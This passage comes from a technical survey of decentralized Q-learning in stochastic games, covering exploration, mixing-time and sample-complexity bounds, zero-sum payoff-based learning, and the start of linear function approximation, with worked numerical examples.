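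μ_min ≥ κ · (ρ/A)^(nH + 1).

For the mixing time, run two copies of the chain from different starting pairs. A starting pair already fixes the player's first action, so allow one extra step. After H + 1 steps, each copy is in any given state with probability at least β, and one can link their random choices so that they meet with at least that probability. The copies are still apart after m such attempts with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which bounds the distance to the stationary distribution. It falls to 1/4 after at most log(4)/β attempts, and rounding up adds one more:

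t_mix ≤ (H + 1) · [ log(4)/β + 1 ].

Both bounds have the number of players in an exponent. They describe a game in which only one sequence of joint actions connects two states, and every action in that sequence deviates from the baseline.

The game where two players push or wait can fit this case exactly. The state switches only if both push. Suppose both baselines are always to wait. Then H = 1, κ = 1 and A = 2. With ρ = 0.2, each player pushes with probability 0.1, so the state switches with probability 0.01 per step. A player's state-action chain mixes in 36 steps, compared with an upper bound of about 279. The game spends half its time in each state and the player pushes in a tenth of the steps, so the minimum occupancy is 0.05, compared with a lower bound of 0.001.

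With ρ = 0.02, the state switches once every 10,000 steps on average, and mixing takes about 3,500 steps. Exploring a tenth as often makes mixing almost a hundred times slower, because both players must explore at the same time for the state to switch.

### The full cost in the two-state game

To complete the example of the theorem, let both players receive 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state, with γ = 0.9. The good state is worth 10 to a player who always waits there. If the partner pushes in the bad state, pushing there reaches the good state one step sooner than waiting and is worth 0.9 more. This is the smallest nonzero gap, so ζ = 0.9 and ε is 0.056. A partner who explores changes the result of a push half the time. The effect is largest when the partner's baseline is to wait in the bad state, where the difference in discounted value is 9. Therefore Γ = 4.5, and the prescribed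 exploration rate is 0.00125.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.00125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time | 36 | 3,467 | 887,000 |
| Bound on mixing time | 279 | 27,728 | 7.1 million |
| Minimum occupancy | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00031 |
| Bound on minimum occupancy | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Exploration error | 4.7 | 0.83 | 0.056 |

The last row gives the actual exploration error when both players' baseline policies are to wait. The bad state has zero value if the partner never pushes, but positive value if the partner occasionally pushes by accident, because a player who pushes at every step will eventually push at the same time as the partner. At the prescribed exploration rate, the error is 0.0559, just under the allowed 0.05625, so the bound is almost exact here.

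With the true mixing time and occupancy, the accuracy term is 1.0 × 10¹¹ steps per phase and the mixing term is 2.8 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. With only the general bounds, the two terms are 1.3 × 10¹⁷ and 2.9 × 10¹⁷. One switch is enough to reach an equilibrium from any joint policy, and each player has four policies. With λ = 1/2 this gives p̂ = 1/16, so the theorem requires about 2,200 phases for δ = 0.1. The sharper version of the recursion requires about 75.

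The theorem contains an explicit fifth power of the effective horizon, but the horizon also determines ρ, which determines μ_min and t_mix. In this game ρ equals (1 − γ)²/8. The true minimum occupancy shrinks as (1 − γ)² and the true mixing time grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so the accuracy and mixing terms both grow as the seventh power of the horizon. With the general bounds, both grow as the eleventh power. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore lengthens each phase by a factor of 10⁷ with the true values and 10¹¹ with the bounds, compared with 10⁵ from the explicit fifth power alone.

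For n players and Γ of order 1/(1 − γ), substituting ρ into the general bounds gives an accuracy term of order

( 1/κ ) · [ 16A(n − 1) / ((1 − γ)²ζ) ]^(nH + 1) · 256/( (1 − γ)⁵ζ² ).

The exponent of the horizon is 2nH + 7 in this term and 4nH + 3 in the mixing term. With four players and H = 2, the exponents are 23 and 35. The mixing term has the larger exponent when nH exceeds 2. For a single learner, slow mixing mostly affected the burn-in and mattered little at high accuracy. Here the game fixes ε, so the players cannot make the mixing term matter less by choosing a smaller ε.

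The prescribed exploration rate is sufficient but not always necessary. A player's decision depends on the difference between two entries, and the partner's exploration can raise both. At ρ = 0.02, the value of pushing in the bad state is 0.83 too high and the value of waiting is 0.74 too high. The difference between these errors is 0.08, well within the cut-off of 0.225. In this game, the players would still recognise their best replies at sixteen times the prescribed rate.

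At ρ = 0.2 the difference is 0.47, and a player with an accurate table would abandon waiting. Neither player can switch the state alone, so always waiting is an equilibrium, and abandoning it is a failure by the theorem's standard. But always waiting is also the worst equilibrium in the game. Once one player starts pushing in the bad state, the other's best reply is to push too, and together they reach the good state and can stay there. Heavy exploration would therefore help this team. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes more generally that the phase algorithm reaches some equilibrium in every team, but is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

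### Experiments with much shorter phases

Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. One player moves a shared token up or down, the other moves it left or right, and either can leave its coordinate unchanged. Both players receive a penalty of 1 per step until the token reaches the top-left corner, where it stays with no further penalty. Each player has 1,728 deterministic policies, which makes about three million joint policies. Some equilibria are not optimal. For example, if one player always moves down and the other always moves right, neither can bring the token to the corner by changing only its own policy.

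Gao and colleagues set ρ = 0.4, λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.75, with a learning rate that fell as one over the square root of its index. In one series, the phases lasted 200 steps and their number varied from 10 to 1,000. In the other, there were 200 phases of between 10 and 2,000 steps. For each setting, they ran the algorithm 50 times from random joint policies and recorded the share of phases in which the joint policy was an equilibrium. The average share rose with both the number and the length of the phases. With 200-step phases, all 50 runs had a share above zero once there were at least 20 phases. They take this to mean that play converges from every initial policy, but it only shows that each run reached an equilibrium at least once.

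The experiment also violates the theorem's reachability assumption. No sequence of actions leads out of the corner, so no H and κ work for every pair of states. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on the corner, so the minimum occupancy is zero and the required phase length is infinite. Gao and colleagues don't describe a reset, and without one the players would learn nothing more about the other eight cells once the token reached the corner.

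Suppose restarts repaired this without changing the action values. When the token is two cells below the corner and the other player keeps it in the left column, moving up is worth 0.5625 more than staying. The smallest gap is therefore at most 0.5625, and ε is at most 0.035. Since Γ is at least 1.25, ρ can be at most 0.007, whereas the experiment used 0.4. One of the nine cells has a stationary probability of at most 1/9, and a player takes a non-baseline action there with probability at most 0.0035. The accuracy term alone then requires at least two billion steps per phase, again without constants and logarithms, compared with 200 in the experiment. For δ = 0.1, about 500 million phases would be needed even if every joint policy were one switch away from an equilibrium.

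The experiment therefore provides evidence about the algorithm and suggests that the theorem's bound is very pessimistic, but it does not test that bound.

An earlier simulation by Arslan and Yüksel does satisfy the reachability assumption. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, and the state indicates, with an error probability of 0.3, whether both cooperated in the previous step. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, they ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 joint policies. Play was at an equilibrium at 26 per cent of updates with phases of 10 steps, 78 per cent with 50, 93 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 1,000.

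Short phases work in this game partly because its noise makes the state-action chain mix quickly. Whatever the players do, each state has a probability of at least 0.3 of coming next, so the chain mixes in two steps. The general bound on the mixing time relies on exploration alone to connect the states, and it gives about 1,600 steps. The push-or-wait game has no such noise, and the bound is much closer to its actual mixing time.

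### Phases without a common clock

Gao and colleagues' theorem still requires all players to start and end their phases together. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, let each player choose its own phase lengths, between T and R·T steps. An opponent may then change its baseline midway through a player's phase, so that player's Q-table mixes data from before and after the change.

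A constant learning rate helps players adapt when an opponent changes policy. If a player instead averages all its targets equally and the change comes after k visits to a Q-table entry, the outdated targets still make up half of the average after another k visits. With a constant rate, their weight falls geometrically with further visits, however long the player has been learning. Inertia also helps, because players who keep their baseline policies give the others time to correct their Q-tables.

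The theorem of Yongacoglu and colleagues guarantees an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games if the learning rates are small enough and T is large enough, but it gives no explicit numbers. With n players, the proof guarantees undisturbed stretches of only T/n steps, so the minimum phase length must be n times the number of steps accurate learning takes. The lower bound on the chance of reaching an equilibrium also shrinks, because players may have several opportunities to change policies between undisturbed stretches. In the push-or-wait game with λ = 1/2 and R = 3, the bound is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 1/16.

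Their simulation again went much better than one would expect from such numbers. Two players in a two-state game drew their phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, with ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.08. Of 500 trials, 26 per cent started at an equilibrium, and 62 per cent were at one after 10,000 steps, 97 per cent after 30,000 and 98 per cent after 40,000.

### Two approaches from 2026

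Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, keep the common phases but let each player broadcast one bit per phase, so that the players can aim for the equilibrium with the highest total welfare instead of any equilibrium. In each phase, a player tries a random deterministic policy, with some exploration, and then uses its bit to signal whether it is content. It can signal that it is content only if its policy was close enough to a best response, and it does so with a probability that rises with its own payoff. The joint policy for which all players most often signal that they are content is therefore the welfare-maximizing equilibrium, and each player eventually commits to its own part of it. The method does not need weak acyclicity, but it does need a deterministic equilibrium to exist, at least an approximate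 one, and the best such equilibrium to be unique.

The loss in welfare compared with the best equilibrium grows logarithmically with time, apart from a linear term caused by exploration error. That term equals a constant times the exploration rate times the number of steps. Mixing does not appear in the bound because Kiremitci and colleagues assume that each phase is long enough to produce accurate values. All else equal, the number of trial phases grows with the square of the number of joint policies.

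Players don't need phases if they cannot affect one another's states. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games where each player's state depends only on that player's actions, while rewards may depend on all players. Players update after every step, without a common clock. The average regret, meaning how much more per step a player could have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors.

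The constants in this bound depend on how quickly each player's own chain mixes and covers its own states. Players never have to explore at the same moment to reach a new state, so the number of players does not appear as an exponent. The push-or-wait game is outside this class because its state switches only when both players push. Etesami also assumes that every policy makes a player's chain mix at some minimum rate, and measures rewards by their long-run average, so there is no discount factor. Low regret makes the record of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. If a mediator drew joint policies at random from that record, no player could gain much by ignoring the mediator and committing to a fixed policy of its own. Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium requires a further stability condition on the rewards, and that result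 does not include a rate.

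## Two opponents who keep changing their policies

Freezing all policies for a whole phase guarantees an equilibrium only in weakly acyclic games, a class that excludes matching pennies. Another approach, called payoff-based independent learning, lets both players of a zero-sum game adjust their policies after every step, while each still sees only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. In 2023 Chen and colleagues proved the first finite-sample bound for players who learn this way by moving towards best responses. This last-iterate bound applies to the players' final policies rather than an average over the run.

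### A stationary distribution that moves

When the policies change at every step, the transition matrix changes too. The distribution of the state after k steps comes from a product of k different matrices instead of the kth power of a single matrix. Each matrix has its own stationary distribution, and the state distribution may not converge to any of them. The policies also depend on past rewards, so the sequence of matrices is random.

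The proof regains control by requiring the policies to change slowly. Suppose that in each state a player's policy moves by at most β in total variation distance per step. Compare actual play over z steps with imaginary play in which both players keep the policies they had at the start. After j steps the two joint policies differ by at most 2βj. Adding this up over z steps gives a difference of about βz² at most. The imaginary chain has fixed policies, so it approaches its stationary distribution as usual. After z steps, the actual distribution of the state is therefore within about

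βz² + 2^(−z/t_mix)

of the stationary distribution for the policies of z steps ago, which are still close to the current ones.

With t_mix = 10 and z = 140, the second term is 0.00006. The first term is 0.02 for β = 10⁻⁶ and 0.0002 for β = 10⁻⁸. Up to logarithms, β must be well below 1/t_mix². Here t_mix is the uniform mixing time, which is the worst case over every policy the players might reach, because nobody knows in advance which policies those are.

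The policies must also move slowly compared with the players' value estimates. Let ℓ be the lowest probability a player ever gives to an action and μ the smallest stationary probability of any state. The rarest entry of a player's table then receives an update about once in 1/(μℓ) steps, and with learning rate α it catches up at a rate of αμℓ per step. Meanwhile the opponent can move the true value by up to 2β/(1 − γ) per step. The estimate therefore lags by as much as

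2β / ( (1 − γ) · α · μ · ℓ ).

For γ = 0.9, μ = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.1, this is 4 if the policies' learning rate is 1/100 of the tables' rate, and 0.04 if it is 1/10,000.

### Value iteration with softened best responses

If the rules of the game were known, minimax value iteration would solve it. This method repeatedly applies the minimax Bellman operator to a list of state values, solving one matrix game per state each time. A payoff-based player cannot do this because it never sees which column of the matrix the opponent chose.

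The algorithm of Chen and colleagues splits the task into two loops. Each player i keeps state values vᵢ, a table qᵢ indexed by the state and its own action, and a policy πᵢ. The inner loop lasts K steps and leaves vᵢ alone. At every step, the player first moves its policy slightly towards a softmax response in every state:

new πᵢ(s) = (1 − β) · old πᵢ(s) + β · softmax( qᵢ(s)/τ ).

It then acts, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the entry for the pair it has just visited:

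new qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − α) · old qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α · ( r + γ · vᵢ(s′) ).

After K steps, the outer loop sets vᵢ(s) to the average of qᵢ(s, aᵢ) under the player's own policy. The next inner loop continues from the same state, tables and policies, so all T rounds run on a single trajectory.

Suppose a player's estimates for two actions are 0.2 and −0.1, and τ = 0.1. Softmax gives the first action a probability of 0.95. If the player currently picks that action half the time and β = 0.01, one update raises its probability only from 0.5 to 0.5045.

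The target contains no maximum, so while vᵢ stays fixed, the table estimates the value of each action against the opponent's current policy. If the opponent stops learning, the player approaches a best response to it, up to the smoothing bias. Minimax Q-learning lacks this property because it computes the same cautious policy against weak and strong opponents.

The players send no messages and use the same learning rates. Their learning is still partly synchronized, because in the theorem both players update their state values after the same K steps.

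### The bound for a fixed temperature

Write S for the number of states, A for the larger number of actions and c for the ratio β/α. Let z be the number of steps after which the chain is within β of its stationary distribution under any policy the algorithm can produce. For constant learning rates and K ≥ z, the published theorem bounds the expected Nash gap, up to a constant factor, by the sum of four terms:

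A²T/(τ(1 − γ)³) · ( (1 + γ)/2 )^(T − 1)

A²B·√(K − z)/(τ(1 − γ)⁴) · (1 − β/2)^((K − z − 1)/2)

S·A·z²·√α / ( c(1 − γ)⁴ )

τ · log A / (1 − γ)²

Here B is of order S·A/(1 − γ)² for moderate τ. The first term is the error from stopping value iteration after T rounds, and the second is the influence of each inner loop's starting point. Both decay geometrically. The third term is noise, and the fourth is the smoothing bias, which more data cannot remove.

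To bring the noise term down to ε, α must be proportional to ε². With c fixed, β is then also proportional to ε², and K must be about 1/β up to logarithms. The number of rounds T grows only logarithmically. In total the players need on the order of

S² · A² · z⁴ / ( c³ · (1 − γ)⁹ · ε² )

steps. This is the 1/ε² that Chen and colleagues announced in the first version of their paper, "up to a smoothing bias".

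The sample complexity depends on the mixing time through z, which equals the uniform mixing time up to a logarithmic factor. The 1/ε² term is multiplied by z⁴, whereas for a single learner with a fixed behaviour policy the mixing time affected only the burn-in. Some of this dependence comes from how the proof combines its terms, and a later version has z instead of z² in the noise term, which would make the dependence quadratic. The rest comes from comparing actual visits with the stationary distribution, as the analysis of agents on a network also did.

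For a game with one state, the theorem gives a rate of 1/ε instead of 1/ε² if the gap is measured with the entropy bonus. That gap is at least τ/2 times the squared distance between the players' policies and the softened equilibrium, so the distance still shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

### Four errors that feed one another

The proof tracks four errors. Each has its own Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that would shrink on average if the other errors were absent.

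- V adds up the two players' largest errors in their state values.
- D is the largest value of |v₁(s) + v₂(s)| over all states.
- E is the total squared error of the two q tables, measured against the opponent's current policy.
- G is the largest Nash gap, with entropy bonuses, of the matrix games that the players face in the individual states.

D is needed because each player keeps its own state values. In a zero-sum game the true values add up to zero, but the estimates generally don't. The matrix games of the inner loop are then not exactly zero-sum, and softened best responses need not converge in such games. Together the four errors bound the quantity of interest:

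Nash gap ≤ 4/(1 − γ) · ( 2D + V + G + 2τ log A ).

From one round to the next, V and D obey

new V ≤ γV + 4D + 2√E + 4G + 6τ log A,

new D ≤ γD + 2√E.

Within a round, from one step to the next, the other two obey the following inequalities on average, where C stands for constants that may differ:

new G ≤ (1 − 3β/4) · G + C · ( β² + βE + βD² ),

new E ≤ (1 − αμℓ) · E + βG/4 + C · z²α².

The last term contains the mixing time. It is the price of treating a chain with changing policies as if it were stationary.

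None of these inequalities can be solved alone. Adding the two inner-loop inequalities shows that G + E settles at a small amount plus a constant times D². Substituting this into the inequality for D gives a bound that is multiplied each round by γ plus a constant. This factor can exceed one, in which case the bound grows from round to round and does not control D.

Chen and colleagues therefore use the inequalities twice. They first derive the crude bound on G, then insert it into the inequality for E, where G is multiplied by β and E shrinks at a rate proportional to α. The part of E caused by D is then proportional to c·D², so √E contributes only a multiple of √c·D. If c is small enough, D shrinks by the factor (1 + γ)/2 per round. For γ = 0.9 this factor is 0.95, so reducing D to a hundredth takes 90 rounds, about twice the 44 applications that exact value iteration needs. Once D is bounded,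 the bounds on the other three errors follow.

The size of the smoothing bias also follows from the inequality for V. Each round adds 6τ log A, which accumulates to 6τ log A/(1 − γ), and converting value errors into a Nash gap multiplies this by 4/(1 − γ).

### Lower temperatures, slower mixing

Softmax never gives an action zero probability. With rewards between −1 and 1, the estimates stay between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so every action keeps a probability of at least

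ℓ = 1 / ( 1 + (A − 1) · exp( 2/((1 − γ)τ) ) ).

The players start from uniform policies, and each new policy is an average of the old one and a softmax response. Both give every action a probability of at least ℓ, so their average does too.

This minimum lets Chen and colleagues assume less about the game than earlier analyses of changing policies, which required every policy, or every policy the algorithm encounters, to mix at some minimum speed. They require only that one joint policy exists whose chain can reach every state from every other and does not run in a fixed cycle. The players never have to use or know this policy.

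Suppose that under the good policy, r steps lead from any start to each state with at least δ times that state's stationary probability. Players with minimum probability ℓ choose any given joint action with probability at least ℓ². Over r steps, their chain therefore has at least ℓ^(2r) times the good policy's probability of reaching each state. The coupling argument used for players who explore in phases, with two linked copies of the chain, then gives

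t_mix ≤ r · [ log(4)/(δ · ℓ^(2r)) + 1 ].

The lemma of Chen and colleagues also divides by the smallest stationary probability under the good policy, but this coupling argument shows that the factor is unnecessary.

The bound goes to infinity as ℓ goes to zero, and so can the true mixing time. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-state chain that switches with a probability approaching zero. Players with opposed interests can produce such a chain, as in a zero-sum version of the push-or-wait game. In one state player 2 pays player 1 one unit per step, in the other player 1 pays player 2 the same amount, and the state switches only if both push. Whoever is winning has no reason to push. The loser would benefit from a switch but cannot cause one alone, so it becomes nearly indifferent between its actions and pushes about half the time. The table shows where the algorithm would settle without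 noise for γ = 0.9. For the good policy, the general bounds use one in which both players push half the time.

| | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the winner pushes | 0.015 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Lower bound ℓ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mixing time of the states | 43 | 5,600 | 46 million |
| Bound on mixing time | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁵ |
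| Nash gap | 2.4 | 0.022 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes mixing about 8,000 times slower, even though each state's stationary probability remains 1/2. The theorem's requirement is far stricter than the actual mixing implies. It requires c to be at most a multiple of ℓ³, so the factor 1/c³ exceeds 10⁷⁸ at τ = 1.

Lowering the temperature in this game at least shrinks the Nash gap about as fast as it increases the mixing time. The trade-off is worse when a player has to choose between actions with similar values. If the values of two actions differ by d, a player who uses softmax loses d/(1 + exp(d/τ)) on average. This loss is largest when d is about 1.28τ, where it equals 0.28τ, so the player has to halve the temperature to halve the worst such loss. If the same game also contains a state with a large difference between actions, the probability of the worse action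 there falls exponentially in 1/τ, so reducing the loss in the close decision also reduces exploration in that state.

How much bias remains depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is uniform, so softmax reproduces it at any temperature. Chen and colleagues also simulated a variant in which one of the ties pays player 1 an amount N instead of 0. As N grows, each player almost never uses one of its actions at equilibrium. In 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each, higher temperatures left larger Nash gaps. With N = 100 and exact payoffs, the Nash gap for softened best responses levelled off above zero. The gap for optimistic multiplicative weights, a competing method, converged to zero, but less stably.

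### The cost of removing the bias

Reaching a Nash gap of ε requires a temperature proportional to ε, which makes ℓ exponentially small in 1/ε. In a game with one state and two actions per player, the smoothing bias is at most 2τ log 2. Setting this bound equal to ε makes ℓ about 2^(−4/ε), which is 9 × 10⁻¹³ for ε = 0.1 and 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for ε = 0.05.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, derive a formula for the resulting sample complexity, which gives about 10¹⁷³ rounds for the same small game at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The 1/ε² in the 2023 theorem is therefore the rate of approach to a biased result, and the bound for reaching an actual equilibrium is exponential.

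Their remedy is to move each player towards a mixture that picks an action uniformly at random with probability τ and follows the softmax response otherwise. Every action then keeps a probability of at least τ/A, which shrinks only in proportion to the temperature. The uniform part adds its own bias, which is also proportional to τ.

Four terms of the new bound determine the rate. With μ now the smallest stationary probability of a state under any policy with this minimum, and leaving out S and A, they are

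τ/(1 − γ)³, β/( α·μ·τ²(1 − γ)⁴ ), z·√α/( √μ · τ^(3/2)(1 − γ)⁴ ) and K(1 − β)^K/( τ(1 − γ)⁴ ).

The first term requires τ to be of order ε. The second then requires β/α to be of order ε³, and the third requires α to be of order ε⁵, so β is of order ε⁸. The fourth term requires about 1/β steps in the inner loop, so the sample complexity is Õ(1/ε⁸).

This bound is polynomial but still very large. The same calculation, with the discount factor included, gives a bound that grows with the 28th power of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 10³⁶ steps before any other factor. For games with one state, the 2024 theorem gives explicit constants. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, it requires about 2 × 10²⁷ rounds even with the best choice of learning rates.

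The exponent 8 also treats μ and z as constants. Under the assumption of a single good policy, both depend on the temperature, because they are worst cases over all policies with minimum probability τ/A. The step count is proportional to z²/(μ²ε⁸). By the coupling argument z can grow as τ^(−2r), and μ can shrink as τ^(2r). With τ of order ε, the guarantee then becomes

1/ε^(8 + 8r)

up to logarithms. This is ε⁻¹⁶ if the good policy can reach every state in one step, and ε⁻³² if it needs three. The rate of ε⁻⁸ holds as stated if all policies mix and visit every state at some minimum rate.

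Analyses that assume this directly obtain smaller exponents. Ziyi Chen and colleagues proved a last-iterate rate of ε^(−5.5) in 2021, but their players must share the entropy of their policies with each other. Yang Cai and colleagues later obtained a rate close to ε⁻⁹ without communication, assuming only that every joint policy reaches every state within a bounded expected time.

### Tsallis entropy in place of softmax

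That last assumption, strong reachability, is easy to violate. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give an example with three states. If a player takes a certain action with probability ξ, the third state gets a fraction ξ/(4 + 2ξ) of the visits. This fraction is about 0.0025 at ξ = 0.01 and goes to zero as ξ does. In a game, one player may also be able to block the other's only route to a state. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour require only that some joint policy connects all states and has a finite mixing time, which is essentially the same condition Chen and colleagues use.

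They keep the two loops but change the response that the policies move towards. In place of the entropy bonus that leads to softmax, they use a version of Tsallis entropy, so the response w in a given state maximises

Σ w(a) · q(a) + (4/η) · Σ √w(a).

A larger η means less smoothing, so 1/η plays the role of the temperature. The solution is

w(a) = 4 / ( η² · (x − q(a))² ),

where the number x is larger than every q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to one. An action's probability now falls with the square of its disadvantage instead of exponentially, and its minimum is of order (1 − γ)²/η².

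Suppose two actions differ in value by 1. At τ = 0.1, softmax picks the worse one with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, while a Tsallis response with the same worst-case bias picks it with probability 0.006. Halving the permitted bias lowers these probabilities to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.0016. Tsallis smoothing preserves far more exploration, but at the original bias the player loses 0.006 per round on average instead of 0.000045.

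The regularisation bias in the Nash gap is of order √A/(η(1 − γ)²), so η must grow as 1/ε. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour then obtain a sample complexity of Õ(1/ε⁸⁰), or 10⁸⁰ steps for ε = 0.1. The policies must be updated more slowly than the tables by a factor of order η¹⁵. They regard such small learning rates as a practical limitation and expect a sharper analysis to improve the exponent.

There is also reason to doubt that a single exponent can cover every game. In an earlier version, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2023) derived the exponent 24r + 28, which is 52 for r = 1 and 100 for r = 3. The published version removes r using a lemma that bounds the stationary probability of every state. According to the lemma, if the players' minimum action probabilities are δ₁ and δ₂, every state's probability is at least δ₁δ₂ times the smallest one under the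 good policy.

A game with four positions in a row contradicts this. Player 1 moves a token left or right, and player 2's two actions have no effect. If player 1 moves in both directions equally often, each position has probability 1/4. If it moves right only one time in a hundred, reaching the last position takes three consecutive unlikely moves, and that position's probability is about 10⁻⁶. If player 2 chooses evenly between its actions, the lemma would guarantee a probability of at least about 0.00125. The stated η¹² growth of the mixing time fails in the same way when seven or more consecutive rare actions separate two groups of states. An exponent that increases with r, as in the earlier version, is therefore more plausible.

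By this measure, mixing in uniform exploration needs fewer samples than changing the entropy. Its guarantee has the exponent 8r + 8, and both methods rely on the same kind of good policy. Neither exponent has a matching lower bound.

Both theorems also depend on the opponent using the same algorithm. A blocking opponent using it still makes occasional mistakes that let the other player through. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's guarantee requires that the player have some policy that, combined with the opponent's, connects all states.

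### One learner whose policy changes quickly

Changing the policy slowly matters less when there is no opponent. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, study ordinary Q-learning with a single learner. At every step, the learner picks a uniformly random action with probability ρ and otherwise samples from a softmax over its current Q-values.

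This policy has no small rate β to slow it down. If α = 0.01 and a target lies 10 above the old entry, the entry rises by 0.1. At τ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of that action by 2.7 in a single step, so an argument that treats the policy as nearly constant over a mixing time fails. Earlier finite-time analyses of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action taken instead of the maximum value, assumed a limit on how strongly the policy could react to changes in the table. But SARSA learns the optimal values only if its policy eventually becomes greedy, which such a limit prevents.

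Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy makes the chain irreducible, so that every state can be reached from every other. The chain may run in a fixed cycle. They prove that the expected value of the largest error in the table falls below ε after Õ(1/ε²) steps, the same order in ε as with a fixed behaviour policy.

Their proof uses the Poisson equation. Let f be a function of the state, such as an indicator of visits to one state, and let m be its stationary average. For a fixed policy with transition matrix P, the equation asks for a function h with

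h(s) − (Ph)(s) = f(s) − m,

where (Ph)(s) is the expected value of h after one step from s. If X_k is the state at step k, this gives

f(X_k) − m = [ h(X_(k+1)) − (Ph)(X_k) ] + [ h(X_k) − h(X_(k+1)) ].

The first bracket has mean zero given the past, so it is noise that averages out. The second telescopes when summed over many steps, leaving a remainder that does not accumulate.

When the policy changes, h changes too, so the cancellation leaves small differences between successive versions of h. Nanda and Chen bound these differences by showing how sensitive h is to the policy and the table. Each update moves the table by an amount proportional to α, so the differences stay manageable without requiring α to be small compared with a separate policy rate.

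To bound h without assuming that the chain mixes, the proof uses a lazy chain, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as before. It has the same stationary distribution but cannot run in a fixed cycle. The lazy chain's solution to the Poisson equation is exactly twice the original chain's. For example, if a two-state chain always alternates, its lazy version reaches the stationary distribution in one step. If f is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, the lazy solution is 1/2 and −1/2, and the original solution is 1/4 and −1/4. The lazy chain is used only in the proof, so the learning algorithm doesn't change.

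The weaker assumption makes the bound depend more heavily on exploration. The learner may take an action with probability as low as ρ/A, and a policy that favours the currently best action may seldom reach distant states. A fixed behaviour policy chosen for exploration can visit them more often. But the changing policy can approach an optimal one and collect more reward while learning. Nanda and Chen bound the loss of the policy in use as well as the error of the table.

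The target Q* assumes the best next action, whatever action the learner actually takes, so exploration affects only how quickly the learner's table becomes accurate. Unlike the players in a zero-sum game, this learner therefore does not have to send ρ and τ to zero to remove a bias, and the rate stays at 1/ε². Nanda and Chen suggest that their method could also help analyse learning in games. It would deal with the changing pattern of visits, but an opponent's changing policy also changes the values that a player is trying to learn, and the player's estimates would still have to track those changes.

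## Q-functions restricted to linear combinations of features

The learners so far store a separate number for every table entry, and every bound grows with the size of the table. Five tokens on a ten-by-ten board have 10¹⁰ possible positions. The minimum occupancy is then at most 10⁻¹⁰, and for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the accuracy term of the 2021 single-learner bound is at least 10¹⁶ steps. To learn in fewer steps, a learner has to estimate values for positions it has never visited.

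Linear function approximation does this with d features φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a). Each is a number that describes a state-action pair, such as the distance between two tokens. The learner stores one weight per feature and estimates

Q_θ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ.

After a transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r, Q-learning corrects all the weights at once:

new θ = θ + η · φ(s, a) · [ r + γ · max over a′ of φ(s′, a′)·θ − φ(s, a)·θ ].

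If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 at all others, the update is the same as in tabular Q-learning. With fewer features, one visit changes the estimates for all pairs that share a feature with the visited pair.

In a game, the features can describe the joint action or only the player's own action. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) associates joint-action features with centralised learning and own-action features with decentralised learning.

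### The projected Bellman equation

Applying the Bellman operator T to a weighted sum of features usually gives a table that no weights can reproduce. The learner has to settle for the closest table in its family. Write Π for this projection, which minimises the mean-square distance and weights each pair by its stationary probability under the behaviour policy. Q-learning then looks for weights that solve

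Q_θ = Π T(Q_θ).

At a solution the expected update is zero.

T shrinks the largest difference between two tables by the factor γ, and Π never increases their mean-square difference. But T can increase the mean-square difference, and Π can increase the largest difference, so applying both need not be a contraction.

A game with two states and no rewards shows the problem. Action A always leads to state 2 and action B to state 1, and the behaviour policy picks both equally often. The only feature is 1 for A in state 1, 2 for A in state 2, and 0 for B. The true Q-function is zero everywhere, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Suppose the learner starts at θ = 1, with γ = 0.9. It values state 2 at 2, so the target after A is 1.8 in either state. The weight that fits these targets best is

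(1 · 1.8 + 2 · 1.8) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08.

T lowers the largest entry from 2 to 1.8, and the projection then raises it to 2.16. Each repetition multiplies θ by 1.08, so the estimates grow without limit. If the learner evaluated the behaviour policy instead of taking the maximum, state 2 would be worth 1 on average and θ would shrink to 0.54.

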